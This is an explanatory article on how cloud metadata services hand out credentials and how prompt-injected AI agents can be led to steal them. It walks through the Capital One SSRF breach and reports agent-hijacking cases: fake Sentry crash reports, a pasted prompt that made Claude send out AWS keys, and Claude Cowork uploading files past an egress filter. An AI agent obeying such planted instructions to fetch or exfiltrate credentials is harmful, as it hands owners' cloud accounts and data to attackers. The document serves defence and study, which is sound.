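# Cloud instance metadata services as a source of credentials for hijacked AI agents

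## What is an instance metadata service, and why does it hand out credentials?

An instance metadata service is a local web service that a cloud provider runs for each machine it rents out. Programs on the machine can query it for facts about the machine, such as its name and network settings. On the large clouds, they can also get credentials from it, which are short-lived keys to the renter's cloud account. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run such a service at the same address, 169.254.169.254. Amazon added the credentials in 2012, years before language models began operating computers. The credentials matter for AI agents because many agents now work on these rented machines, and outsiders can sometimes take control of an agent.

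An agent machine is a cloud-hosted virtual machine, container or microVM in which an AI agent runs programs, browses the web or operates a desktop. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others, a container is a lighter isolated environment that shares its host's operating system, and a microVM is a virtual machine pared down to start quickly. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that runs on such a machine. The agent software captures a screenshot or other description of the screen and combines it with the user's task and a memory of earlier steps. The model chooses the next action and outputs a command, such as a click or typed text, which a separate program called the orchestrator carries out. These steps repeat until the task is finished.

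An agent's model reads the user's instructions and the contents of the screen together, so an attacker can plant text where the agent will come across it and try to pass it off as an instruction. This technique is called prompt injection. Jones and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot touch the agent platform or the model's weights and can only plant content in a web page, a linked PDF or spreadsheet, an error message from a tool, or a banner that the model reads off the screenshot. If the injection works, the hijacked agent follows the attacker's instructions with whatever tools and access its owner gave it. Jones and colleagues list theft of tokens and other sensitive data among attackers' goals. They attribute part of the danger to the fact that agents "inherit the ambient permissions of the environment they operate in". On a cloud machine, many of those permissions come through the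 metadata service.

### The keys that programs used to carry

Programs in the cloud often call other cloud services, for example to read a file from storage or write a record to a database. Each call needs credentials that prove which account is making it. On EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines, these were once a long-term access key and secret key that somebody had to put on the machine. *A Safer Way to Distribute AWS Credentials to EC2*, by Kruse, a security engineer at Amazon, shows that developers commonly typed both keys into the program's source code. Kruse advised readers to search their code for such keys and consider replacing any they found, since they probably did not know who had copied them.

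A writer for Sumo Logic, which ran its own software on EC2, had also seen people pass keys around in scripts and store them in machine images, the templates from which new machines start. Anyone who stole the keys to an unrestricted account controlled everything in it.

Careful companies could protect their keys better, but it took effort. Sumo Logic gave each application its own keys with narrow permissions, its own operating-system user, and a configuration file that only this user could read. It also encrypted the keys in the file, but the encryption key was fixed and stored in the code, so this could only slow a thief down. Amazon shows a secret key only once, when it is created, so the company also had to keep encrypted copies in a database for machines it would start later.

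The keys were still hard to change. Replacing one meant updating every machine that held it, and the number of machines might grow and shrink by the hour. *IAM roles for Amazon EC2*, part of the current documentation from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, singles out the machines that Amazon starts on a customer's behalf, for instance when a fleet expands to meet demand. No administrator is at hand to install a key when these machines start.

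On 11 June 2012, AWS (2012) announced a feature that "manages the muck of securely distributing your AWS access keys". The metadata service would now deliver the keys to the machine, so customers no longer needed to store them on disk or change them by hand.

### From role to signed call

Normally, an administrator first creates a role, which is an identity inside the cloud account that has permissions but no permanent key of its own. The administrator then writes a policy stating which calls the role may make and on which resources. In Kruse's model example, the role may fetch one named configuration file from storage and do nothing else, not even list the files beside it.

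Next the administrator attaches the role to a machine, either at launch or later. The role is the cloud identity whose permissions the machine receives. Google calls it a service account, and Microsoft calls it a managed identity. An administrator can attach only one role to an EC2 machine, but many machines can share a role, and AWS notes that any change to the role affects all of them.

The cloud then issues temporary credentials for the role and makes them available through the metadata service. A program on the machine fetches them with an ordinary web request to 169.254.169.254. Routers do not forward traffic to this link-local address, so the request works only over the local network link. Google Cloud's *About VM metadata* and Microsoft's *Azure Instance Metadata Service* state that the exchange never leaves the physical host.

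Developers rarely write this request themselves. According to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*, Amazon's software libraries and command-line tools fetch and use the credentials automatically. To switch Kruse's sample program to a role, the developer only deletes the lines that held the keys.

The reply that the library receives looks like this, with invented values:

```
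{
  "Code": "Success",
  "LastUpdated": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
  "Type": "AWS-HMAC",
  "AccessKeyId": "ASIA-INVENTED-ACCESS-KEY",
  "SecretAccessKey": "invented-secret-key",
  "Token": "invented-security-token",
  "Expiration": "2026-12-01T15:00:00Z"
}
```

A caller needs only three of these fields to act as the attached role until the expiry time. The access key identifies which credentials the caller is using. The library uses the secret key to compute a signature over each request, which Amazon checks, so the key itself is never sent. The security token, in the field named "Token", is sent with every call and marks the other two values as temporary. (AWS sometimes calls it a session token, but it is different from the session token that IMDSv2, the newer version of Amazon's metadata service, requires before it will answer a query.) AWS explains how to use the three values from outside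 the machine, for example to test a policy.

The last step is renewal. Amazon makes new credentials available at least five minutes before the old ones expire, and the library retrieves them. A program can run this way for years without a permanent key being stored on its disk. This is an improvement over 2011, when a forgotten configuration file could hold a key that stayed valid until someone cancelled it.

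Google and Azure return something simpler, a single string called an access token. The sample replies from Google Cloud and from Microsoft's *How to use managed identities for Azure resources on an Azure VM* both show a lifetime of 3,599 seconds, or about an hour. Both are bearer tokens, so anyone who presents the string gets the access. The program includes the string with each call and doesn't sign anything. An Azure token works for one target service, which the program names when it requests the token. By default, a Google token carries every access scope that the owner has set for the machine. An access scope is a coarse limit on which kinds of call the machine may make.

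### What else the service returns

Credentials are a small part of what a metadata service holds. The sample reply in Microsoft's documentation is well over a hundred lines long and includes the machine's location, disks and network addresses, the administrator's user name, the public keys accepted for login, and identifiers for the subscription the machine is billed to. An intruder could use these details to work out what environment they are in, but few of them are secret.

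A new machine often needs a start-up script that installs software and connects it to other systems, and owners commonly deliver that script through the metadata service. Amazon calls this material user data, Azure also has a user-data field, and Google keeps start-up scripts among its metadata entries. A script that connects to a database needs a password, and the easiest place to put it is in the script itself. AWS warns against doing so, because no authentication or encryption protects the data and potentially any software on the machine can read it. Google Cloud gives a similar warning about private keys that customers write to its metadata server.

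Some software has put serious secrets in user data. Cluster API Provider AWS is a tool that builds Kubernetes clusters, groups of machines that run containers, on EC2. It generates the certificate authorities that the cluster's security depends on, and before version 0.5 it put them in the user data. The tool's *Userdata Privacy* points out that processes on the machine can retrieve that data unless a local firewall stops them. Since version 0.5, the tool has stored the secrets temporarily in a separate secrets store, and the user data holds only a script that downloads them.

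Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives related advice for Google's cloud, which is to keep the start-up script in cloud storage and put only its address in the metadata. Moving the secret this way gives limited protection, because the new machine still has to fetch it, normally with the permissions of its attached role, and any other program on the machine can use the same role. Operators can protect the secret by deleting it, or by withdrawing the permission to fetch it, once the machine has started. The time limit in the Kubernetes tool serves that purpose.

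### Why every program on the machine shares one identity

A metadata service has no user accounts or passwords. Its design assumes that anything able to send it a request from the machine is allowed to have the answer.

The security boundary for these credentials is the whole machine. Google Cloud states that any process able to query the metadata address has access to all the values there. Microsoft describes its service as "unauthenticated and open to all processes on the VM". An Azure machine can have several managed identities at once, but Microsoft explains that all code on the machine can request tokens for any of them, so assigning a different identity to each program does not separate their access.

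Google and Azure require a particular header, a labelled line sent with a web request. The header does not work as a password, because its value is the same for every customer and is printed in the vendors' manuals. Any program running on the machine can supply it as easily as the vendor's own library does. The header shows that the sender meant to address the metadata service, and Microsoft describes it as a mitigation for server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server send a web request that the attacker chooses. Azure also rejects requests containing a header that proxies typically add when they forward traffic.

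On Google's Shielded VMs, programs can reach the metadata server over an encrypted connection that requires a client certificate. This prevents an attacker from impersonating the server or tampering with its replies. But every process on the machine can read the certificate, which Google Cloud says is deliberate, so that they can all keep using the service.

On 12 June 2012, a day after Amazon's announcement, its customer Sumo Logic added a note to an article on key management, warning that the convenient new feature had "an Achilles heel" because any user with access to the machine could get valid credentials with one simple web request. Sumo Logic judged the older method, keeping keys in protected files, to be the stronger defence if an attacker took over a single ordinary user account, because that user could not open another application's file. It thought Amazon's scheme was better at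 limiting the damage over time, because an attacker had to keep access to the machine to keep getting valid keys. It proposed combining the two by requiring a program to present a second credential, protected by file permissions and used only to unlock the first. IMDSv2's session token does not serve as this second credential, because any program on the machine can request one.

The trust assumption is defensible for an ordinary server. A company that runs its own application on its own machine has chosen all the software there, and in 2011 an intruder who could run code on it would often have found the keys in a file anyway. But Unit 42 observes that whoever compromises a virtual machine gains its permissions, and says this is arguably worse than losing the data on it, since such machines tend to be short-lived.

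The assumption is much weaker on a machine that runs an AI agent. The owner has not chosen all the software, because the model decides as it works which programs to run and what to download, partly based on text that strangers wrote. The agent's tools, a script it has just downloaded and the owner's monitoring software all use the same attached role, so the calls they sign all carry the same identity. Google Cloud tells customers to sandbox any process that should not be able to reach the metadata server. On an agent machine, the agent is the process that most needs sandboxing.

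### Amazon, Google Cloud and Azure compared

The three services look alike from inside a machine. They differ more in what they hold when nobody has configured anything.

| Cloud | Address | Required header | Identity on a new machine by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon EC2 | 169.254.169.254; IPv6 address fd00:ec2::254 if the owner enables it | IMDSv1: none. IMDSv2: X-aws-ec2-metadata-token, with a session token as its value | No attached role; a narrow "instance identity role" is always present |
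| Google Compute Engine | 169.254.169.254 or metadata.google.internal; fd20:ce::254 on IPv6-only machines | Metadata-Flavor: Google | Yes, on machines made with the web console or the gcloud command-line tool |
| Azure | 169.254.169.254 | Metadata: true | None |

On Azure, an administrator has to tick a box or add a parameter to give a virtual machine a managed identity, according to Microsoft's *Configure managed identities on Azure virtual machines (VMs)*. Without that identity, the machine can't get an access token from the metadata service.

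On EC2, too, the administrator must choose to attach a role. The instance identity role in the table is separate. Amazon creates one for every machine, and its credentials are always in the metadata. According to AWS, only five of Amazon's services accept them, for narrow purposes such as updating a Linux machine's host keys (which identify the machine to people who connect to it) or sending security telemetry, and customers cannot attach policies to this role. One of the five is Systems Manager, Amazon's tool for administering fleets of machines. If the customer has turned on a setting called Default Host Management Configuration, Systems Manager can use the identity role to identify a machine and then pass it a management role, so a machine launched without an attached role may later receive one.

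The header requirement on an EC2 machine also depends on settings. AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* lists the combinations. If none of the launch settings, the account or the machine image specifies a version of the service, the new machine accepts both, including the one that needs no header.

Unlike the other providers, Google Cloud gives machines an identity by default. When a customer creates a machine with the console or gcloud, Google attaches the Compute Engine default service account unless the customer picks another account or asks for none. In some organisations this account automatically receives the Editor role, which allows changes to most resources in the project. Google strongly recommends turning off this automatic grant. It is off by default for organisations created after 3 May 2024, but older ones may still have it.

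Access scopes partly limit this. The default scopes on a new machine let it read from cloud storage, write logs and performance data, and do a few lesser things, so a token from the metadata server gives far less access than the full Editor role. But Google regards scopes as a legacy mechanism and warns that they do not apply to calls made over gRPC, one of the protocols its services support. It recommends opening the scope fully and controlling access through the account's roles. If the owner of an agent machine in an older organisation opens the scope but forgets to restrict the roles, every program the agent runs can use the Editor role.

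## How did the Capital One breach of 2019 work?

A metadata service answers only requests from its own machine, so an outsider who wants the credentials must get software on that machine to request them. In 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, obtained the credentials of a firewall that the US bank Capital One ran in Amazon's cloud. She probably did this by server-side request forgery (SSRF), making the firewall send a web request that she chose. She then used the credentials to copy data about roughly 100 million people, most of it from credit card applications.

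### Fetching an address for a stranger

Many websites fetch addresses that their users supply. Fastly, a company that sells web security products, gives the example of embedding a YouTube video in a social media post. When the user pastes in the video's address, the social network's own server requests that page, picks out a title and a picture, and displays them in the post.

An SSRF attacker gives the server an address that the site's designers never meant it to visit. A company's internal services often accept any request from the company's own network, on the assumption that outsiders cannot send one from there. The server is on that network, so its request gets through.

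Someone who enters the metadata address, 169.254.169.254, into a browser at home reaches nothing of interest, but an EC2 server that requests it may receive temporary credentials for the role attached to the server. If an outsider can make the server request that address and display the reply, the outsider obtains the credentials.

Unit 42 examined one such flaw, in the project-tracking program Jira, on six public clouds. Its researchers point out that SSRF exposes a service meant for local use to the whole internet. Running the vulnerable program in a container does not prevent this, because by default an application in a container can query the host machine's metadata service.

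### From the firewall to the storage buckets

Most of what is certain about the Capital One breach comes from the criminal case. *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (Martini, 2019), a sworn statement by an FBI agent, sets out the evidence and draws heavily on the bank's own logs. A federal appeals court reviewed the case after the trial in *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (Forrest and Sung, 2025). Judge Forrest wrote the court's opinion, and Judge Sung dissented over Thompson's sentence.

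Thompson had worked as a systems engineer on S3, Amazon's storage service. More than two years after leaving, she began breaking into the accounts of Amazon's cloud customers. She wrote a script that scanned millions of public internet addresses associated with Amazon's cloud. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021), she was looking for misconfigured web application firewalls. A web application firewall inspects requests before they reach a website and blocks those that look like attacks. The servers Thompson was looking for had a configuration mistake that let commands from outside reach them and run.

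Capital One had such a server. Its logs record a first attempt to get at its data on 12 March 2019, from an address belonging to a commercial VPN service, which hides a customer's location. The bank later found a file of Thompson's that contained three commands:

1. The first obtained credentials for a role whose name ended in "WAF-Role", WAF being short for web application firewall.
2. The second used that role to list the bank's storage buckets, the containers in which S3 keeps files.
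3. The third copied data from the buckets that the role had permission to read.

Capital One ran the commands and confirmed that they worked. Its logs also show when Thompson used them. On 22 March somebody using the firewall's role repeatedly listed the buckets and copied files, including credit card applications. The listing commands came from Tor, a network that relays traffic through several computers to conceal its origin, and some of the copying commands came from the VPN service. Once Thompson had the credentials, she could use them from her own computer. The copies went to a server at her home.

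Capital One told the FBI that the firewall's role did not normally list buckets, so the activity on 22 March was unusual. But the bank learned of the theft only when an outsider reported it nearly four months later.

Thompson had listed the buckets again on 21 April and saved more than 700 names in the file with the three commands. The file ended up on GitHub, a site for sharing code, at an address that included her full name. In June she posted lists of stolen files in a Slack channel and sent Twitter messages to Kat Valentine, a security professional, with links to the data and threats to distribute it. On 17 July somebody the bank did not know emailed Capital One's address for reporting security problems and pointed to the file on GitHub. According to Forrest's opinion, Valentine reported the breach.

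The bank confirmed the intrusion on 19 July and then called the FBI, according to a Justice Department statement quoted in BigDATAwire's *Capital One Hack Highlights Poor Data Security Practices* (2019). Agents arrested Thompson on 29 July.

Thompson collected credentials from at least 200 entities, including Capital One, and stole data from at least 30. She also used some of the credentials to start new machines in customers' accounts and mine cryptocurrency on them, leaving the customers to pay the bill.

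### What analysts had to infer

The complaint does not specify how the first command obtained the credentials, as TechTarget's *Capital One hack highlights SSRF concerns for AWS* noted soon after the arrest. Evan Johnson, who managed a security team at Cloudflare, argued on his blog that everything pointed to SSRF against the metadata service. A former Capital One security employee told TechTarget that this was plausible, but stressed that they did not know the bank's current set-up.

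Krebs on Security, journalist Brian Krebs's news site, then published an account from an unnamed source with direct knowledge of the investigation. According to this source, the firewall was ModSecurity, an open-source product, and a misconfiguration let Thompson make it relay requests to the metadata service. The service returned the credentials of the firewall's own role, which could list and read the files in any bucket.

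Other reconstructions were possible at the time. An analyst published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, simulated the attack on the assumption that Thompson had shell access, meaning she could run any ordinary command on the server, but admitted that "we simply don't know" how she got in. An attacker with a shell doesn't need SSRF, because a program on the machine can query the metadata service directly.

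Amazon's statements make SSRF the more likely explanation. In August 2019 Stephen Schmidt, the chief security officer of its cloud division, wrote that "we believe a SSRF attack was used". By October a spokesperson was referring to "the SSRF technique used in this incident", as quoted in CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*. Amazon had little to gain from saying this, because critics were already blaming it for leaving customers exposed to SSRF. Its statements do not confirm the Krebs account's claim that the firewall was ModSecurity, which still depends on an unnamed source.

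### The losses and the sentence

Capital One said the breach affected close to 100 million people in the United States and close to 6 million in Canada, according to CircleID's *Woman Charged with Capital One Data Theft Affecting 106 Million* (2019). The appeals court put the US figure at 98 million. The stolen applications contained names, addresses, dates of birth and credit histories. The bank had encrypted some fields, such as Social Security numbers, or replaced them with stand-in values, but it told the FBI that the data included about 120,000 Social Security numbers and 77,000 bank account numbers. It said the thief did not obtain any card numbers or passwords.

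Martini put the number of stolen applications at "likely tens of millions" and gave no size in bytes. Krebs on Security (2019) mentions tens of gigabytes, but that figure comes from Thompson's Slack posts and refers to other corporations' data. The 700 bucket names are not a measure of what she took either, because she could copy only from buckets that the role was allowed to read.

The breach cost Capital One an $80 million fine, according to Finextra's *Appeals court rules Capital One hacker's sentence was too light*, and a $190 million settlement with customers, according to the Associated Press' *A former tech worker was sentenced to probation and time served* (2022).

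In June 2022 a jury convicted Thompson of wire fraud and six counts of computer fraud and abuse. The federal guideline range was 14 to 17.5 years in prison, and prosecutors asked for seven. That October Judge Robert Lasnik sentenced her to time served, about 100 days, and five years of probation. He later ordered her to pay over $40 million in restitution.

The appeals court threw out the sentence on 17 March 2025 by two votes to one. Forrest wrote that Lasnik had given too much weight to Thompson's personal history and had wrongly found that she did not act maliciously. She had not sold the data, but she had bragged about it, looked into ways to profit from it and encouraged others to attack vulnerable accounts. Sung dissented, writing that an appeals court should not substitute its own view of a reasonable sentence for the trial judge's.

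According to CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker*, Lasnik then gave Thompson much the same sentence again: time served, five years of supervised release (three of them in home confinement), and 250 hours of community service. He also kept the $40.7 million restitution order.

### Who was to blame?

Amazon denied fault from the start, telling Krebs on Security that neither the metadata service nor its system for managing permissions had caused the breach "in any way". Capital One had misconfigured a firewall, and Amazon holds customers responsible for what they install on their machines.

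Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, to ask what part the company had played. Schmidt replied on 13 August 2019 that "SSRF was not the primary factor". He blamed the firewall error first, and said that Capital One had made it worse by setting permissions "likely broader than intended". According to Schmidt, SSRF was one of several ways an attacker could have reached the data after getting through the firewall. He added that Amazon gave customers clear guidance on SSRF and sold a firewall that could block it.

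Schmidt also told Wyden that Amazon knew of no other SSRF compromise of significant scale, though customers might not have reported some small ones. According to Banking Dive, he promised that Amazon would scan for misconfigured customer firewalls and do more to help customers narrow their permissions.

His point about permissions is strong, and some of Amazon's critics shared it. Erik Peterson, the founder of the cloud company CloudZero, told TechTarget that stolen firewall credentials "wouldn't matter" if the role had very specific permissions. The former Capital One employee explained that roles often end up with broader permissions because a developer in a hurry who sets them too narrowly will get many requests to fix things that no longer work, so it is easier to allow too much. Capital One had a whole team for Amazon permissions and had built a tool, Cloud Custodian, that could detect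 excessive ones, but neither prevented the breach.

The critics' best reply was that Amazon had known about the weakness for years and its competitors had already acted. In October 2019, Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to investigate. *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, a statement from Wyden's office, argues that Amazon "shares some responsibility" for the theft. The senators wrote that Google had built in mandatory protection against SSRF in 2013 and Microsoft in 2017, and that a researcher had publicly demonstrated the danger to Amazon's customers in 2014.

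Peterson described the attack at a major security conference in 2015 and says he recommended a required header to Amazon staff afterwards, but "nothing ever happened". Michael Wardrop, a security engineer at Netflix, wrote in a since-deleted tweet that Netflix had asked Amazon for the same thing and had not received a satisfactory response.

Amazon called the senators' letter baseless. Its spokesperson told CRN that the attacker could have substituted other methods for SSRF, "given the level of access already gained". This argument depends on Thompson having had substantial access before she forged any request. In the Krebs account, she did not. The misconfiguration allowed her to forge requests, and she could do nothing else until the metadata service gave her credentials. If that account is right, a metadata service that rejected her request would have blocked this method, and Amazon has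 not said publicly what other method she could have used.

However, a required header might not have stopped the attack. It stops an attacker who can choose the address but cannot add headers, and the published accounts do not establish how much of the relayed request Thompson controlled. Requiring a header also risked breaking existing programs that used the metadata service. Peterson thought dozens or even hundreds would break, and Johnson acknowledged the same difficulty.

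The number of victims counts against Amazon's view that this was one customer's mistake. According to the appeals court, Thompson got credentials from at least 200 entities. Prosecutors said the campaign targeted misconfigured firewalls. Capital One, one of the victims, had a cloud security team that the consultant Scott Piper ranked among the most respected in the field. When so many customers can lose their credentials this way, it makes sense to change the service that issues them as well as asking each customer to be more careful. Amazon later introduced IMDSv2, although a critic writing on dotat.at thought it mostly served to answer the criticism.

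### The same route in August 2026

Seven years after Thompson's arrest, attackers were using SSRF to try to steal cloud credentials through MLflow, an open-source platform for building and running AI models and agents. MLflow has more than 60 million downloads a month, according to SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*. Its webhook feature automatically sends a message from the server to an address the user chooses when an event occurs. Users can also send a test message and see the reply. On a default MLflow server, anyone who could connect could use this feature without logging in.

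MLflow's developers had added protection against SSRF in version 3.10.0, but it was incomplete. The server checked the address a user supplied but could then contact a different one. MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 and lists cloud metadata services among the places an attacker could reach. The server returned the reply, so an attacker could read any credentials in it. Version 3.15.0 fixes the flaw.

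The flaw became public on 2 August 2026 and received its catalogue number on 17 August. Within hours, the security company watchTowr saw attacks. On 19 August the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit and urged federal agencies to install the fix within two weeks.

watchTowr's evidence comes from honeypots, decoy servers that a security company sets up to attract attackers. Its analyst Yordan Ganchev told Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026) that attackers were trying to extract credentials from "well-known internal IP addresses and services". This is good evidence that they still regard the metadata service as worth attacking. It does not tell us how many real organisations lost credentials, and Ganchev named no victims. Robbie Mueller of the security company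 ArmorCode warned against judging the exposure by MLflow's download figures. As in 2019, he said, the damage would depend on the permissions of the stolen identity.

### From forged requests to running code

An AI agent can expose its owner to much the same attack that Capital One suffered, because prompt injection can lead the agent to send a stranger's request from inside the owner's cloud. As at Capital One, the permissions of the attached role limit the damage. If the role can read every storage bucket, anyone who gets its credentials can too, and may be able to do it from their own computer, as Thompson did.

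The difference is how much the attacker controls. If the usual reconstruction is right, until Thompson had the credentials, she could only make the firewall forward requests. Some defences against SSRF, such as requiring a header, rely on the attacker being limited in this way.

Many agents can write and run programs, so an attacker who hijacks such an agent can have it send a complete request, including the required header. This is closer to the shell access that the Cloud Security Alliance analyst assumed than to what Thompson probably had. An agent that can only fetch web pages is more like Capital One's firewall, and a required header can still protect its owner if the attacker can't make the agent add one.

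## How can a hijacked agent reach the metadata service?

An attacker who wants the credentials from an agent machine must get the agent to request them, and must then get hold of the reply. Five conditions have to hold at once, and different people control them:

1. The agent reads hostile text and obeys it. The attacker writes the text. The agent's user influences whether the agent comes across it, and the model's developer influences whether the model obeys.
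2. The agent can send a web request from the machine. Whoever builds the agent decides this by choosing its tools.
3. The machine can reach the metadata service. On the large clouds it can by default, though the owner can often block the route.
4. The machine has an attached role. The owner decides this, although Google attaches an identity to many new machines unless the owner declines it.
5. The reply can get back to the attacker. The owner can limit where the machine sends data, and the attacker looks for a route that the limits leave open.

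The owner can stop the theft by preventing any one of these conditions, and has the most control over the middle three. Preventing the first or the last is harder to rely on.

### Getting the agent to obey and the reply out

Most attempts to hijack a well-defended model fail. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts on one benchmark. The success rate rose to around 5–6% when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt between them.

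Coding agents did far worse in an attack that the security firm Tenet published in June 2026. Tenet planted fake crash reports in Sentry, a service that collects errors from running software. Each report contained a command that looked like Sentry's own advice, and an agent asked to fix the open errors would run it. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* gives Tenet's success rate as 85% across Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, three widely used coding agents. An attacker needs only one attack that works, and Tenet measured a single one that it had chosen to publish. Anthropic's figure is an average over a benchmark, so the two results are consistent.

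The hostile text can also come through the agent's own user. In a security exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt included instructions to read a file of AWS keys and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did both in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic explains that its model-level defenses check for departures from what the user wants, and here the user had pasted in the instructions. The keys came from a file, but an attacker could use the same kind of prompt to request credentials from the metadata service.

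An owner can restrict an agent's outgoing traffic to keep stolen data from leaving, but the agent needs some connections to do its work. A filter limited Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, to approved sites, which had to include Anthropic's own. An outsider showed that a malicious file could contain both instructions and the key to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination. Anthropic has since changed the filter to reject keys that aren't the user's.

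Even a tool that only reads web pages can send data out. In one of Unit 42's tests, a web page contained instructions for an assistant to add a summary of the user's conversation to an address on the attacker's site, then open that address. The attacker could then read the summary in the site's logs.

A program can use the credentials on the machine and send out only what it finds. Mitiga (2026) describes a fake job-interview project whose files contained hidden instructions for coding agents. If the user had let the agent run commands without approval, the agent collected AWS credentials, explored the cloud environment and sent data out in under two minutes. The attack ran on a workstation, but a program on a cloud machine running an agent could do the same with the credentials of the machine's attached role.

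### Three means of sending the request

Every web request uses a method, such as GET, which reads a page, or PUT, which normally stores something. The security company Tenable explains that IMDSv1 answers a plain GET request, Google and Azure also require their own header, and IMDSv2 first requires a PUT request with a header. What an attacker can get therefore depends partly on how much of the request the agent can control.

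| Means | Choice of method | Added headers | How the agent gets the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that only fetches addresses | None: GET | No | As text from the tool |
| Browser on the agent's desktop | Little: GET for an address or link, sometimes POST for a form | No | By reading the screen |
| Terminal or downloaded program | Any | Yes | As the program's output |

Microsoft's MarkItDown, which converts documents into a simple text format, is an example of the weakest means of reaching the metadata service. Agents can call it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. In January 2026 researchers found that its MCP server would fetch any address it received, including internal ones. According to the security company Bishop Fox, an attacker could use it on an EC2 machine to retrieve the attached role's credentials. Petri's *Critical MCP Server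 Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways* specifies that this applies to machines using IMDSv1, as one would expect of a tool that sends only plain requests.

LibreChat, a ChatGPT clone with extra features, lets users give an agent "actions" that call other web services. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66201* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's catalogue of flaws, warns that a logged-in user could make the model use these actions to reach cloud metadata services. Version 0.8.1-rc2 fixed that flaw, but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-69222* (2026) reports that the same version did not, by default, restrict which services actions could reach. LibreChat's actions also support several request methods and custom headers, so a metadata service's header requirement may not stop them.

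Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users build and can connect to outside services, had a similar weakness. In November 2025 a researcher used one to get an access token from Azure's metadata service. BeyondMachines explains that the log-in settings let the researcher define a header, which met Azure's requirement. According to SecurityWeek, the token could have given access to the cloud infrastructure OpenAI used, and the researcher said OpenAI rated the flaw high severity and quickly patched it.

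The researcher in that case had configured the tool, but an attacker who only plants text on a web page usually has to work with the settings the owner chose. A tool with fixed headers is therefore of limited use to the attacker, even when the agent obeys. The location of the tool also matters. The token belonged to OpenAI because the request came from OpenAI's machines. A fetching tool hosted by the agent's vendor can reach the vendor's metadata service but not the one on the owner's machine.

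### What browser rules prevent

An agent that operates a desktop can open a browser and enter the metadata address. The browser sends a GET request, and the agent cannot change the method or add a header from the address bar. Google's and Azure's services refuse such a request, but IMDSv1 answers it. The browser displays the response as a page, which the agent reads from the next screenshot.

Browsers' long-standing same-origin policy stops a script on one site from reading another site's replies unless the other site allows it. *Local Network Access*, a newer draft specification from the web standards group WICG, requires the user's permission before a public site can even send requests to local addresses. It aims to stop public websites from attacking devices such as home routers, but it counts every address beginning with 169.254 as local, so it also covers the metadata address.

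The rule covers script requests, the images and other files that a page loads, and frames, which show one page inside another, according to MDN's *Local network access*, a reference page for web developers. Chrome introduced the permission prompt in version 142, according to the University of Illinois' *Google Chrome Local Network Access Permission*. In Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026), a discussion among developers of the software underlying Chrome, a developer wrote that Firefox was releasing its own version.

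The rule requires a page to get permission before it loads the metadata service's reply in a frame. Without the rule, a hostile page might load the reply there, and an agent looking at the screen could read it even though a script could not.

But the rule does not stop the agent from opening the address directly in a tab. Chromium developers confirmed in February 2026 that Chrome enforced no such restrictions on main-frame navigation, where a whole tab goes to a new address. If hostile text leads the agent to enter the metadata address or click a link to it, Chrome does not ask for permission.

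The permission prompt is also less useful on an agent's machine. Its designers expected a person to see it and question an unexpected request, such as a support forum trying to contact their printer. On an agent's machine, the agent operates the browser, and an agent that already obeys the attacker could click "Allow". It is safer for the owner to set the browser to refuse local requests without prompting, where the browser supports such a policy. The owner should also disable the browser's developer tools, which can send requests with methods and headers that the address bar can't set.

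### Code that can send any request

An agent with a terminal has none of these limits, and it can also use one reply to compose the next request. The same is true of a program the agent downloads and runs, even if the agent has no terminal.

Unit 42 demonstrated this in 2025 with an investment assistant that it built for the purpose. One of the assistant's agents could run Python code in a container to draw charts. The researchers asked that agent to query Google's metadata service with the required header, and it returned an access token for the machine's service account. They built the assistant with two agent frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen. They blamed the attacks' success on insecure design and configuration, not on the frameworks.

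In that test, the attacker was a user chatting with the assistant, so the first and last conditions were easy to meet. The attacker could type the request and read the token in the reply. Unit 42 showed in separate tests that a web page could hijack the assistant to extract a conversation and that the assistant could fetch credentials, but it did not combine the two.

Unit 42 also obtained credentials from the metadata service through an agent on Vertex AI, Google's AI platform. Its researchers wrote the agent to be malicious and deployed it themselves. The test confirmed that code in a hosted agent could reach the service, but it did not measure how easily an outsider could hijack one.

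### Amazon's warning

Amazon warns customers about this risk on Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents and their tools in microVMs. The platform's Runtime service hosts agents, Code Interpreter runs code that models write, and Browser gives an agent a web browser. An owner can attach to any of the three a role, which Amazon calls an execution role.

AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* tells owners to take care with the role's permissions, since "any code or actor running inside the VM can access these credentials". This is because AgentCore supplies credentials in the same way as EC2. According to the access-management company BeyondTrust, it delivers the role's temporary credentials to the microVM, where software reads them from the microVM Metadata Service (MMDS). Any other program that gets into the microVM can read them too.

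On an ordinary server, an attacker must first find a flaw that lets them run code. Code Interpreter is designed to run new code, so an attacker who controls the agent doesn't need such a flaw. When Unit 42 tested the tool, MMDS even accepted plain GET requests.

The owner cannot solve this by choosing a different network mode, because AWS says the microVM gets its credentials through MMDS in every mode. A restrictive mode might make it harder to send the credentials out, but programs inside the microVM can still request them.

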